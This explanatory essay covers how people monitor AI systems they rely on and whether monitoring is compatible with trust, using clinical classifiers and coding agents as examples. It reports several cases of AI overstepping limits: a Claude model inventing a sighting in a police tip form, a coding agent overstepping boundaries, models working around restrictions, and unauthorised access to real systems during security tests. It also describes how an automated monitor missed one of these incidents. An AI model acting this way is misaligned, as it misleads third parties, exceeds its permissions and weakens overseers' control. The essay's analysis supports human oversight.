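# How people monitor AI systems they rely on, and how monitoring affects trust

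## What does it mean to monitor an AI one already relies on?

Monitoring means checking, after deciding to rely on someone or something, whether the job is going properly, and correcting it if it is not. People monitor employees, builders and autopilots, and now artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Monitoring an AI system can mean rechecking an X-ray the software has labelled, approving a command before a program runs it, or reading a log the next morning.

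Philosophers ask whether someone who keeps checking really trusts. Psychologists and engineers study how well people check machines and why they stop, and their work on automation began before the AI systems now in everyday use. Lawmakers require human oversight of some AI systems. They all face the same difficulty. Trust tends to make people check less, but a system that sometimes fails may be safe to use only because somebody checks it.

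*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) describes Bob, a lung specialist who has to say whether a chest X-ray shows COVID-19. He runs the image through a classifier, a program that has learned from many labelled images how to label a new one, and reads its prediction. Another example is a programmer who hands tasks to a coding agent. When she asks it to fix a bug, the agent opens files, rewrites parts of them, runs commands and reports back at the end.

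### Relying, trusting and deserving trust

Bob and the programmer are trustors, the parties who rely on another, and the classifier and the agent are the trustees they rely on. Ferrario borrows a definition of reliance from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who says that to rely on a person, artefact or natural process to do something is to act on the supposition that it will. Bob relies on the classifier to compute an accurate prediction, and the programmer relies on the agent to fix the bug without breaking anything else.

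Goldberg's definition requires action but not belief, so Bob can doubt the classifier and still rely on it. It also requires nothing of the trustee's mental states. *How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) uses a narrower definition, which requires the trustor and trustee to share a goal. This excludes a standard example from the philosophy of trust, in which Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his regular habits, because Kant did not intend to help anyone tell the time. It is hard to say whether a classifier shares Bob's goal of a correct diagnosis, and Goldberg's definition has the advantage of not raising the question.

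Trust is harder to define. Psychologists mostly treat it as an attitude. In a much-cited 2004 definition, John Lee and Katrina See described it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Many philosophers describe trust as reliance plus some extra factor, and a few hold that it consists partly in not monitoring. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, such as accuracy and robustness, that make trust in it well placed. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, distinguish these properties from a user's belief that the system has them. This distinction matters because a system can seem more or less trustworthy than it is, as Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*.

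Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust an AI. They start from trust between people, which they think involves counting on the other person's goodwill or on their response to an obligation. A classifier has no goodwill and recognises no obligations, so Bob can only rely on it, as he relies on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people do treat AI systems as things they can trust. In one experiment, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". A critic can accept this and still think people are mistaken to treat AI this way. Ferrario argues instead that philosophers have never agreed on what trust adds to reliance, even between people, because each proposal meets counterexamples. For instance, a confidence trickster counts on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. So there is no settled human standard for AI to fall short of, and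 Ferrario proposes treating trust as a property that every case of reliance has to some degree. The disagreement is a reason to look for another account, but it does not show that trust adds nothing to reliance.

The question of monitoring arises on either view. Even if Bob merely relies on the classifier, a wrong label can harm his patient, so he has to decide whether to look at the scan again. The critics' position arguably makes that decision more pressing, because it implies that the classifier has no conscience he can count on.

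### Where monitoring begins

Loi and colleagues take their definition of monitoring from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, whose book *Trust Theory* (2010) divides it into two parts. The first is checking, which is behaviour "aimed at ascertaining whether" the trustee's action has succeeded, or whether some state of the world has come about or still holds. The second is intervening, which means "dealing with the possible deviations and unforeseen events" and adjusting the process. Bob checks when he compares the label with the image, and intervenes when he overrules the label. The programmer checks when she reads the changed lines of code and runs her tests, and intervenes when she stops the agent or undoes its edits.

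A check meant to find errors is still a check when it misses one. For this reason, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish attempted from successful verification. This distinction matters in practice for programmers who use AI to analyse data. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that some earlier studies found that looking over the data by eye worked as a check, while others found that it made people overconfident in wrong results.

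Intervention also includes more than repair. In an earlier paper, *Trust and control* (2000), Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish control that pushes a trustee to avoid mistakes from control that limits the damage after a mistake. For measurement purposes, Loi and colleagues count only behaviour that uses the trustor's time or other resources, such as the hours a professor spends supervising a doctoral student.

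On this account, monitoring starts only once the trustor intends to rely on a particular trustee. Checking the reputations of several candidates beforehand does not count. A hospital that tests a classifier on a thousand old scans before buying it is not yet monitoring it, and neither is a programmer who compares the test scores of rival agents.

Testing an AI before adopting it is different from monitoring it, although people call both checking. A trial on old scans shows how often a classifier errs, which helps a hospital decide whether to use it, but the trial can't show whether the classifier has erred on this morning's patient. Monitoring means checking work that has already been delegated, when there may be an error to catch and still time to correct it. If testing before adoption also counted as monitoring, someone who investigated ten agents for a month, picked one and then let it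 work unattended would count as a heavy monitor, and their care in choosing would be mistaken for suspicion of the agent they chose.

Distinguishing monitoring from prior evaluation requires dividing time into episodes. For Loi and colleagues, a reliance relation concerns one goal and ends when the trustee achieves it or the trustor calls it off; a long working relationship is a chain of such relations. When the programmer reads the code that the agent wrote on Monday, she is monitoring Monday's task. Her reading also helps her decide whether to hand over Tuesday's task, so for that task it counts as prior evaluation.

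In Bob's case, it is hard to tell whether he is monitoring the system or still deciding whether to rely on it. Before deciding whether to follow the classifier's label, he consults the documentation, compares the system's specifications with recent research, interrupts colleagues on their rounds to ask for second opinions, and gets a data engineer to build him an interface to the model's technical details. Ferrario's description supports both readings. At first, Ferrario says that reliance starts when Bob decides to consult the system and generate a prediction, and ends when he decides whether to follow that prediction, so everything he does in between is monitoring. Shortly afterwards, though, Ferrario describes Bob as doing all this before he decides to rely on the system's outcomes. By Loi and colleagues' rule, his efforts would then not count as monitoring and would belong with the trial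 on old scans.

The two descriptions differ in which task Bob delegates. If he delegates the labelling of the image, he begins to rely on the classifier when he submits the image. If he delegates the judgement on which treatment is based, he relies on the classifier only once he treats the patient according to the label, and monitoring would mean something like watching how the patient responds. Neither description is wrong, but under the second, a physician who examined every label before acting on it would never monitor the classifier's labels, although he would be doing what most people mean by overseeing a machine. The first description is therefore more useful for questions about oversight. It still has a limit, because a physician who has already settled on a diagnosis and runs the classifier afterwards out of curiosity has consulted it without relying on it.

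Coding agents are a less puzzling case because the programmer starts relying on the agent when she sends the request. By the time she sees any result, the agent has already changed files and run commands.

### Reported trust, reliance and checking

Experimenters mostly use "reliance" in the narrower sense of following the AI's output. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from an AI. They measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by whether the dermatologists changed their answers. When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched in about 10 per cent of cases. When the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept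 their answer in about 86 per cent. Neither figure shows how closely the dermatologists looked at the lesion again, because one who kept an answer may have checked the advice against the image feature by feature or may have ignored it.

Researchers can observe what people report about their trust, whether they follow the output, and whether they check it. With Bob, each can change while the other two stay the same.

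Suppose the hospital starts to require a second reading of every scan. Bob now checks more than he did, but if his second readings agree with the classifier as often as his casual glances used to, he follows the same share of its labels and his opinion of it stays the same. Now suppose that, with the rule still in force, a run of patients with unusual lungs comes in. Bob's readings contradict the classifier more often, so he follows it less, though he checks no more than before. He may well still give the same answer as last month on a questionnaire about the system in general. Trust can also change on its own. Ferrario imagines Bob under hospital policies that oblige him to carry out a sequence of checks whatever he thinks of the system. His confidence grows as he learns more about it, but the checks stay the same. The labels he accepts need not change either, if the checks determine which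 ones he accepts.

Research on actual users finds gaps of this sort. Everett and colleagues review studies in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study with the reverse pattern, in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but shifted their judgements about as much on the advice of either. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes 16 clinicians who worked with a system that predicts patients' risks. Novices used its displays to structure their own analysis, while experts used them to test the model's logic, so a clinician's use of the system does not show whether they were checking it. With so few participants, the study illustrates this point more than it establishes it.

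*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether reported trust and checking go together. It surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. About 37 per cent agreed that they generally trust the chatbot's answers, and 67 per cent that they double-check information before acting on it. The correlation between the two answers was 0.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The survey also covered requesting improvements, correcting the chatbot and approving its actions, which are closer to intervention. These behaviours had small positive correlations with trust, around 0.2, but the correlations were no longer statistically significant when Pyae used ranks instead of raw scores.

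The survey rules out a strong tendency for trusting users to report less checking, but not a weak one. It measured each attitude or habit with a single question, and people may misjudge how often they check. When Pyae removed five participants who had given identical answers throughout, the correlation moved to −0.12, still too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

Many studies provide no evidence on this question because they measure one of trust, reliance and monitoring but draw conclusions about another. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) found this problem in research on explainable AI, where experimenters had used the weight people give to a system's advice as an objective measure of trust. The paper argues that this weight measures reliance because it is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude and should be measured with a questionnaire. Questionnaires can also mix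 these concepts. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for literature reviews, 63 participants rated how far they trusted its summaries "without additional human checking", and 22 gave a high rating. Because this wording combines trust and monitoring in one item, the paper does not treat the ratings as evidence that anyone would skip the checks.

Researchers measure checking least. Blanchard and colleagues classified 18 studies of how people handle errors in AI answers. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined verification. Even experiments meant to increase checking usually recorded only whether people followed the answer in the end. If users follow an AI more after a change to its interface, that measure can't show whether they checked its answers and found them sound or stopped checking. They may also follow it more without having changed their opinion of it.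 *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites evidence that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes a lot of effort.

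## What forms does monitoring take?

A trustor can verify each output, approve each action beforehand, watch the work, check a sample, read the records afterwards, follow the results over months, or have somebody else do any of these. These forms of monitoring differ in the resources they require, what the trustor sees, and when they happen. Their timing largely determines whether they prevent harm or only reveal it.

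### Timing and reversibility

The harm from an AI's error can come minutes or months after the error itself. If Bob's classifier mislabels a scan, nothing happens to the patient until a physician acts on the label. If the programmer's agent deletes the wrong folder, she loses the files at once but can restore them from a backup. If the agent emails a customer the wrong price, she cannot unsend the message.

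To prevent harm, the trustor has to find and correct the error before the harm occurs, or at least while it is still reversible. Suppose the classifier mislabels a scan at noon, the patient is due to start a drug at three, and a second reading takes an hour. Bob has time to act on the second reading if he asks for it at one o'clock, but if he waits until half past two, he has to delay the treatment or go ahead without the result.

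Reversibility is a matter of degree. Restoring a shop's database brings back the data, but not the orders the shop lost in the meantime. Trustors can also limit the damage before the work starts. The programmer can have the agent work on a copy of the code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises users of Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, to run it in a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. These precautions reduce the harm from a late or missed check, though they are not themselves monitoring.

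### Verifying each output

People verify an output by comparing it with other evidence before using it. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist whose own reading of a skin lesion contradicts the AI's. He is tempted to overrule the AI, but he knows that it is more accurate on average than physicians with his experience, so he uses a tool that highlights the parts of the image that contributed most to the prediction. The highlighted areas are far from the lesion. He thinks they are very unlikely to have anything to do with it, so he follows his own judgement.

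The dermatologist investigated because he disagreed with the AI. If he had misread the lesion as the AI did, he would have had no reason to investigate. Verification catches errors that conflict with something the trustor knows or can find out, so it helps to consult other people and other evidence. Ferrario and Loi's list of monitoring activities includes discussing an output with colleagues, patients, the people who decide on a patient's behalf, and data engineers. In Bob's case, a colleague could point out a shadow he overlooked, a patient could mention an old lung injury, and an engineer might know that the training images came from a different type of scanner.

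The list also includes assessing data quality. For a single scan, this could mean checking that the image is sharp and belongs to the right patient. If a technician has swapped two patients' images, Bob could reread the image many times without finding the mistake.

Verifying a result can take as much work as producing it. To verify a label properly, Bob has to read the X-ray, which is the job he gave to the classifier. Having two readings may improve accuracy, but it saves him no time. The programmer can often check with less effort, because she can run automatic tests on the new code in seconds. However, tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, and reading a two-thousand-line change might take her longer than writing it would have. Skimming the results takes even less effort, but it can leave her overconfident.

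A label has no effect until somebody uses it, so Bob can always verify it in time. The programmer can read the code before her company uses it, but by then the agent has already run its commands. If one of them erased data or sent a message, the finished code may not show it. Verifying every output lets her control which results to use, but not how the agent produces them.

### Approving each action

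With an agent, the trustor can check earlier, before the agent acts. Coding agents can show a command before running it and wait for the programmer to accept or reject it. Anthropic similarly advises users of its browser agent to review proposed actions before approving them, "especially on new websites".

Bob's classifier takes no actions, but some medical systems do. Ferrario and Loi distinguish between conventional systems, which make a prediction from a patient's data, and integrative systems, which can also collect data from the health record on their own and update the record. Physicians make the final decision in both cases, but a wrong entry could mislead the next clinician who opens the record. A hospital might therefore require a physician to approve each entry before an integrative system adds it.

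Approval comes early enough to prevent permanent harm if the person recognises the bad action. The programmer will probably notice a command that deletes the wrong folder. She is less likely to notice a problem in a long script, because the command that starts it does not show what it does. Approval also protects poorly against a bad plan made up of reasonable steps. An agent might make ten sensible edits and fix the wrong bug. If it skips a necessary step, such as backing up a database, she gets no request that would alert her to the omission.

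If an agent must ask for approval before running each command, it waits until the user answers, so she can't leave it to work overnight. After approving dozens of harmless commands, she may also stop reading them. She can reduce the number of requests by letting the agent read files and run tests without asking, and requiring approval only for riskier actions such as deleting files or sending data over the internet. Developers can also set limits. For example, Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from trading stocks or bypassing captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

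Under such rules the AI has some discretion, and the trustor has to predict which actions will be dangerous. How hard a task looks is a poor guide to that danger. In *Claude "Hacked" My Website (But It Didn't Go Rogue)*, Furze describes giving a seemingly simple task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which then "went to extreme lengths to get the job done". By Furze's account, the agent overstepped some clear boundaries and took advantage of Furze's own lapses in common sense. One anecdote cannot show how common this is, but it suggests a risk for programmers who supervise an agent closely only when the task looks difficult.

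### Watching the work and interrupting

The programmer can also let the agent work without asking and follow along on her screen. She sees which files it opens and which commands it runs, in order. This helps her notice problems that are hard to see in a single step, such as the agent spending ten minutes rewriting code unrelated to the bug. She can then stop it before it wastes more time.

A user watching an agent work cannot stop a step that has already run. The agent can delete a folder faster than she can read the command, so watching works against harm that builds up gradually but does little against a single fast, permanent action. Stopping the agent halfway through renaming a function can also leave the program with a mix of old and new names, and she then has to undo the changes or finish the job herself.

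Watching also takes her attention for as long as the task lasts, which cancels much of the benefit of delegating it. Bob has nothing to watch, because the classifier returns its label in one step.

### Spot checks

A trustor who cannot check everything can check a sample. Bob might reread one scan in ten, chosen at random. If he always recognises a wrong label when he rereads a scan, he has a 90 per cent chance of missing any particular error. But if the classifier makes 20 errors in a month, the chance that he finds at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Spot checks are therefore a good way to find out that a system makes errors, but they give any one patient little protection. How large the sample should be depends on how much effort checking takes and how much harm an error does.

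Bob could also choose which scans to reread. Ferrario and Loi describe physicians examining suspicious outputs to decide whether each one is valid. Checking only suspicious outputs is efficient if errors tend to look odd, but it misses wrong labels that look plausible, which a random sample would include. The programmer might likewise read every change to the code that handles payments and skim the rest, which makes sense if she is right about where a mistake would do the most damage.

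If Bob rereads the sampled scans before anyone acts on them, he can prevent harm to those patients. Most scans are not in the sample, and the patients they belong to get no protection unless an error in the sample prompts Bob to go back over the rest.

### Reviewing records afterwards

Agents usually leave a record of what they did, often called a log or transcript. The programmer can read it the next morning and learn things the finished code would not show her, for instance that the agent skipped a test or downloaded a file from an unfamiliar website. A hospital can keep a similar record of each image, the classifier's label and the physician's decision. Keeping records takes few resources and does not slow down the work, but reading them takes time, and an organisation may put it off until something goes wrong.

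A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how late this kind of check can come. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generating example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a police website that collects information about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model submitted the site's tip form at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," then described an invented sighting of someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

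Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later. The police, who had not known about it until then, called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, groups the incidents it covers into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

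The tip did no known damage because it went to spam, not because of Anthropic's monitoring. Police searched the website's records and found that the tip had never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why it went to spam. If it had reached investigators, they would have had more than two months in which to waste time on it or question an innocent person. They also had no access to Anthropic's records, so Anthropic was better placed to notice the error than the people it could have harmed.

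A person asked to approve the form would very likely have refused. But a company that has a model carry out tasks on random web pages presumably does so to avoid having a person attend to each one. A ban on submitting forms would have taken less effort than human approval. ABC News reports that Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, type in personal data or make destructive submissions, but had not forbidden submitting forms in general. The company had set limits in advance and left everything else to the model's discretion.

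This gap also matters to people who read the records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours in its report are forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The false tip does not fit this description well, because Claude had no restriction on forms to work around. Someone searching the records only for broken rules could have missed the tip, unless they counted it as "destructive".

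A late review still has some value. Anthropic could tell the police to disregard the tip, and it said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. But when an action is permanent, reviewing the records can only reduce the consequences and help prevent a repeat.

### Tracking outcomes over time

Some faults show up only across many cases. A classifier might miss more infections in older patients than in younger ones, or become less accurate after the hospital buys a new scanner. To find such patterns, Bob's department would have to compare many labels with what later turned out to be true. Ferrario and Loi list several activities of this kind: analysing errors, discussing possible biases in the training data, and assessing trade-offs in performance, such as whether catching more infections is worth more false alarms.

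The programmer can keep a simpler tally, such as how many of the agent's changes she later had to undo. This is useful because developers update the models behind their agents, so an agent that handled a type of task well last month may handle it differently now.

Tracking requires many cases. Suppose the classifier has been mislabelling 5 per cent of scans. If Bob's department finds eight errors in the next hundred scans, it has only weak evidence of a decline, because an unchanged classifier would make at least that many errors about one time in eight. If it finds 40 errors in 500 scans, which is the same rate, chance is a much less likely explanation.

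It also requires knowing the right answers, which hospitals may learn for some patients but not others. If physicians order a laboratory test mainly for patients whom the classifier labels as infected, they will discover its false alarms but few of the infections it missed. The classifier's record will then look better than it should. Testing some of the other patients would correct this but would cost more.

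Tracking usually comes too late to help the patients whose cases make up the statistics. Loi and colleagues use a definition of monitoring that treats each task as a separate episode, so under it tracking counts mostly as evaluation before the next task. But if a hospital delegates a year of chest X-rays as one job, a review in March counts as monitoring because the job is still in progress, and the hospital can make corrections for the remaining nine months.

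### Handing the checking to someone else

Bob can ask a colleague to reread the scans, and the programmer can ask a teammate to review the agent's code. Organisations also assign people to oversee AI systems, sometimes because the law requires it. The trustor then sees only the checker's verdict, or nothing if the checker reports only problems and finds none.

Suppose the classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 scans and a colleague who rereads them all catches four errors in five, leaving ten wrong labels. This assumes she does as well on the classifier's errors as on other difficult scans. If the classifier fails mostly on scans that people also find hard to read, she might catch only 20 errors and leave 30. A second checker helps most when their mistakes have different causes from the system's.

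Delegating the check also changes whom Bob has to trust. If he acts on his colleague's verdict without looking at the scan, he relies on her and has to consider whether to monitor her work. He could reread some of her scans himself or ask a third physician to do it, but he would then rely on that rereading, and the last check in any such chain goes unchecked. Delegation can still be worthwhile, since Bob may find it easier to judge one colleague's competence than a thousand labels.

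The checker can also be a program, often another AI model. These programs can review far more material than people can, and some are fast enough to act before harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for a model's attempts to break out of a testing environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other checkers review transcripts after the work is finished.

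People who use automated monitors have to decide how far to trust them, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic had used an automated search to check about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The search found three, which Anthropic announced in July. It had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rather than through a routine check on the search.

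Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the checker works, but with only four cases, a checker that caught just 60 per cent of such incidents would still find them all about one time in eight. Claude was also reviewing its own transcripts, and a model that fails to treat an action as wrong while performing it may make the same mistake when reviewing it.

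Anthropic published this result 19 days before it discovered the Philadelphia tip. The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic was searching for serious security breaches and considers the tip much less severe. But a user who read the result as a general assurance about Claude's behaviour would have been mistaken.

### The forms compared

People can combine these forms. The programmer might require the AI to get approval before any permanent action, run tests on the finished code, and read the log only if a test fails.

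| Form | What the trustor sees | Main cost | Errors it can catch | In time to prevent harm? | Discretion left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying each output | The finished result | Up to the effort of doing the task | Results that conflict with other evidence | Yes for information, no for actions already taken | How to produce the result |
| Approving each action | The next proposed step | Frequent interruptions | Steps that look wrong on their own | Yes | Very little |
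| Watching and interrupting | Steps as they happen | Attention throughout the task | Work heading in the wrong direction | Yes for gradual harm, rarely for one fast action | Wide, until someone interrupts |
| Spot checks | A sample of the work | Grows with the sample | Repeated errors | Only for sampled items | Wide |
| Reviewing records | The steps taken, after the event | Reading time | Steps that leave no trace in the result | Only if the harm is slow or reversible | Wide during the task |
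| Tracking outcomes | Error rates and trends | Collecting many correct answers | Biases and declining accuracy | For later cases only | Wide in each case |
| Delegating the check | The checker's verdict | The checker's work, plus any checks on the checker | Errors the checker can recognise | Depends on when the checker looks | Depends on the checker's powers |

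## Is monitoring incompatible with trust?

Many philosophers think that people who monitor someone do not fully trust them. In Wanderer and Townsend's 2013 example, parents hire a babysitter and then watch her over a remote video feed, which seems to show that they do not trust her. The programmer who approves every command before her coding agent runs it seems to be in the same position. But philosophers disagree about why watching the babysitter conflicts with trusting her, and some of their reasons do not apply to other kinds of checking or to software.

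### Four arguments that they conflict

Annette Baier, whose 1986 article on trust shaped the modern debate, later wrote that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits" and leaving people to get on with their work. On this view, parents who install a camera trust less to the extent that they supervise more. But economising on monitoring still allows some of it. According to *Baier's Hume*, she thought trust could go wrong through constant checking and testing, but also through avoiding any check for fear of insulting the other person. She did not think trust was always worth protecting, either. In *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values*, she described it as "easily wounded and not at all easily healed", but said that it is good only when the people involved share some worthwhile enterprise.

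Russell Hardin argued in 1992 that trusting someone partly means giving them discretion over something one cares about, and so risking that they will abuse it. Parents who watch a babysitter on video can rush home when something goes wrong, so they accept less risk than they would by trusting the babysitter.

In *Trust and Belief*, Arnon Keren starts from people's reasons for trusting. He borrows the idea of a preemptive reason from Joseph Raz, who used it to explain authority. People usually weigh their reasons against one another and act on the balance. A preemptive reason excludes some of the others from that weighing. For example, a footballer who accepts a referee's decision follows it instead of weighing it against his own view of the foul.

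Keren finds the same structure in taking someone's word. He imagines a speaker, Sandy, who asks her listeners to take her word for something. If they do, she cannot criticise them for failing to weigh all the other evidence, because that would withdraw her request. Someone who had only given them a piece of evidence could fairly make that criticism. Keren extends this to trust in general, which he says requires both believing that a person is trustworthy and treating that belief as a reason not to take certain precautions. In a later chapter, he describes trust as declining to take precautions against the trustee's failure. On this account, the parents may well believe that the babysitter is reliable, but while they watch the feed they are not treating that belief as a reason to forgo precautions.

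C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, defines one form of trust as an attitude of not questioning that something will do what one relies on it to do. Someone with this attitude tends to accept immediately that the thing will work, and to set aside questions about whether to accept it. A novice climber who keeps testing the rope with her weight relies on it to save her life, but does not yet fully trust it. An experienced climber doesn't think about the rope and can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen describes a training method in which climbers repeatedly jump off the wall from slightly above their last anchor until falling bores them. They may have known from the start that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, but the practice turns that knowledge into trust.

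Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because their attention is limited. In a 2021 New Statesman essay, he argues that people who questioned every book, car and app each time they used it would barely be able to act.

### What exactly is the conflict?

These arguments support different conclusions, which the philosopher Emma Gordon distinguishes in a 2022 reply. The strong thesis is that monitoring a trustee's performance of a task in itself means not trusting the trustee with that task at that time. The moderate thesis is that monitoring erodes trust. If checking leaves trust intact or helps it grow, the moderate thesis is false, but the strong thesis could still be true because it concerns what trust is rather than what monitoring causes.

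Gordon attributes the strong thesis to Baier and Nguyen, among others, but some of their remarks support only weaker claims. In her best-known sentence on the subject, Baier compares trust to a fragile plant that "may not endure inspection of its roots". This means that inspection may destroy trust, which is the moderate thesis.

Nguyen's account also allows a good deal of questioning. If a friend who knows everything about films says something that sounds wrong, a person can doubt that claim and still trust the friend about films, because the general disposition remains. People can also ask general questions about something they trust. Nguyen imagines Esi, a scientist who studies the failings of human memory, including her own. She still trusts her memory as long as she does not question what she remembers about breakfast or her next appointment. By the same reasoning, Bob could track the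 classifier's error rate all year and still trust it with each scan, provided he accepts each label without questioning it.

A person can also monitor a system without questioning it, because monitoring is behaviour and questioning is a state of mind. Bob might reread every scan because a hospital rule requires a second reading, without ever wondering whether the label is right. Nguyen's definition does not clearly exclude trust in that case. He also presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside others, such as counting on a person's goodwill, so monitoring that conflicts with this form need not conflict with all of them.

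### Gordon's counterexamples

In Gordon's first case, someone trusts a reliable relative with a task and, partway through, happens to be where they cannot help seeing the relative at work. Their trust may well suffer if they watch with suspicion, but otherwise seeing the relative makes no difference to it. Gordon therefore narrows the moderate thesis to monitoring that expresses an intention to reduce risk, and later narrows the strong thesis in the same way. The case is a limited objection, because Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition of monitoring already excludes observation without such a purpose.

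The second case is more damaging to the narrowed thesis. Sam and Alice have trusted each other for ten years when Sam accidentally sends Alice a message meant for a colleague he is having an affair with. Alice agrees to give the relationship another chance if he ends the affair. Gordon uses the literature on couples therapy to describe what might happen next. Therapists often support some checking after an affair, because the unfaithful partner's promises have become nearly worthless as evidence. He might keep receipts, call by video from wherever he says he is, or let his partner inspect his phone and computer. Alice plainly intends these checks to reduce her risk, so the narrowed thesis predicts that they will erode what trust she has left, but the therapists expect them to help rebuild it.

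The therapists Gordon cites also set limits on checking. Glass speaks of "lengthening the string" as the unfaithful partner proves reliable. Others recommend agreeing on how long the surveillance will last, since a couple can get stuck in the roles of guard and suspect. Gordon accepts that checking alone rarely repairs a relationship and that couples also need things like forgiveness and better communication, but she claims that checking is plausibly indispensable. The evidence for that claim is weaker, because it is mostly case studies and clinical advice. Couples who agree to checks also do many other things to save their relationship, so it is hard to say how much the checking contributed without comparing them to similar couples who did not check. But the moderate thesis says that checking erodes trust, and a few cases in which checking helped would be enough to refute that thesis as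 a general rule.

Because this case concerns Alice's trust in Sam as a person, a defender of the moderate thesis might restrict it to trust with particular tasks. Gordon replies that trust in a person affects trust with particular tasks. If Sam says he will come straight home after work, Alice is more likely to trust him to do so after two months of agreed checks than on the day after she learned of the affair.

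Checking can also help when the person being checked has done nothing wrong. In another of Gordon's examples, Margot has been seeing Aiguo for a couple of months. A previous partner disappeared with her money, so she finds it hard to believe Aiguo when he says he will pay for their weekend away. A period of checking could give her the evidence she needs to trust him. Gordon also describes Francesca, a new CIA recruit who has passed extensive vetting. An experienced colleague shadows her at first and stops when it becomes clear that she is competent. Lives could depend on her work, so the agency needs more evidence before trusting her than an ordinary employer would.

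Francesca's case most resembles how organisations introduce AI systems. A hospital might have physicians reread every scan during a classifier's first three months and fewer afterwards. The early rereading could give physicians the evidence that later leads them to trust the classifier, and it would not be a sign of suspicion towards this classifier in particular.

### Does trust begin only when monitoring ends?

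None of these cases directly refutes the strong thesis. Its defenders can say that the affair destroyed Alice's trust, that the checks gave her evidence, and that she trusted Sam again only once she had stopped checking. They can also say that the CIA began to trust Francesca when her colleague stopped shadowing her. On this view, monitoring can help build trust, but the two never occur at the same time.

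Gordon thinks it is at least as plausible that the affair weakened Alice's trust without destroying it, and that her remaining trust helps explain why she chose to monitor Sam instead of leaving him. On this interpretation, she checks less as he proves reliable, and her trust recovers. On some evenings, she checks whether Sam is coming straight home and also trusts him, to some degree, to do so.

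Alice's decision to stay does not settle whether monitoring is compatible with trust. She may still have some trust in Sam as a person, but the strong thesis is about trusting someone with a particular task at a particular time. Or she may only hope to trust him again. Nguyen, citing Pamela Hieronymi, mentions a distinction between trusting people and merely entrusting them with something, which means acting as if you trusted them in order to build trust. A defender of the strong thesis can say that Alice entrusts Sam with coming home on time but does not yet trust him to do it.

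The defender has more trouble with gradual change. Suppose Alice phones Sam at work every evening in the first month, once a week by the third, and not at all from the fifth. If trust begins only when monitoring ends, she starts trusting him on the first day of the fifth month, even if she learned nothing new that day. The defender could reply that in the third month she already trusted him on the evenings when she did not phone. Bob's spot checks show why this reply is unsatisfying. If he rereads one scan in ten, chosen at random, the strong thesis implies that he trusts the classifier with the other nine but not with that one, even though his opinion of the classifier is the same for all ten.

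Allowing for degrees of trust avoids this result. Hieronymi defends what she calls a purist's notion, on which one person trusts another to do something only to the extent that they trustingly believe the other will do it. This standard is demanding, but "to the extent" leaves room for partial trust, so Alice can have some trust in Sam even on an evening when she checks. Partha Dasgupta's 1988 version of the strong thesis similarly treats monitoring as incompatible with trust only beyond some threshold. Defenders who allow for partial trust or a threshold give up the claim that any checking excludes trust, but they can still hold that more checking goes with less trust, other things equal. Loi and colleagues try to turn this view into a measure.

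Gordon also suggests how Alice might differ from the parents with the video feed. Both want to reduce a risk, but Alice also wants to restore trust. This partly supports those who think monitoring and trust are incompatible, because someone who wants to restore trust has probably lost it. The suggestion is more persuasive as an explanation of why some monitoring builds trust than as proof that the two can coexist. A programmer who reads all of her agent's changes to find out whether she can safely stop reading them has much the same aim as Alice, and she may not trust the agent yet either.

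### Believing a system trustworthy and checking it anyway

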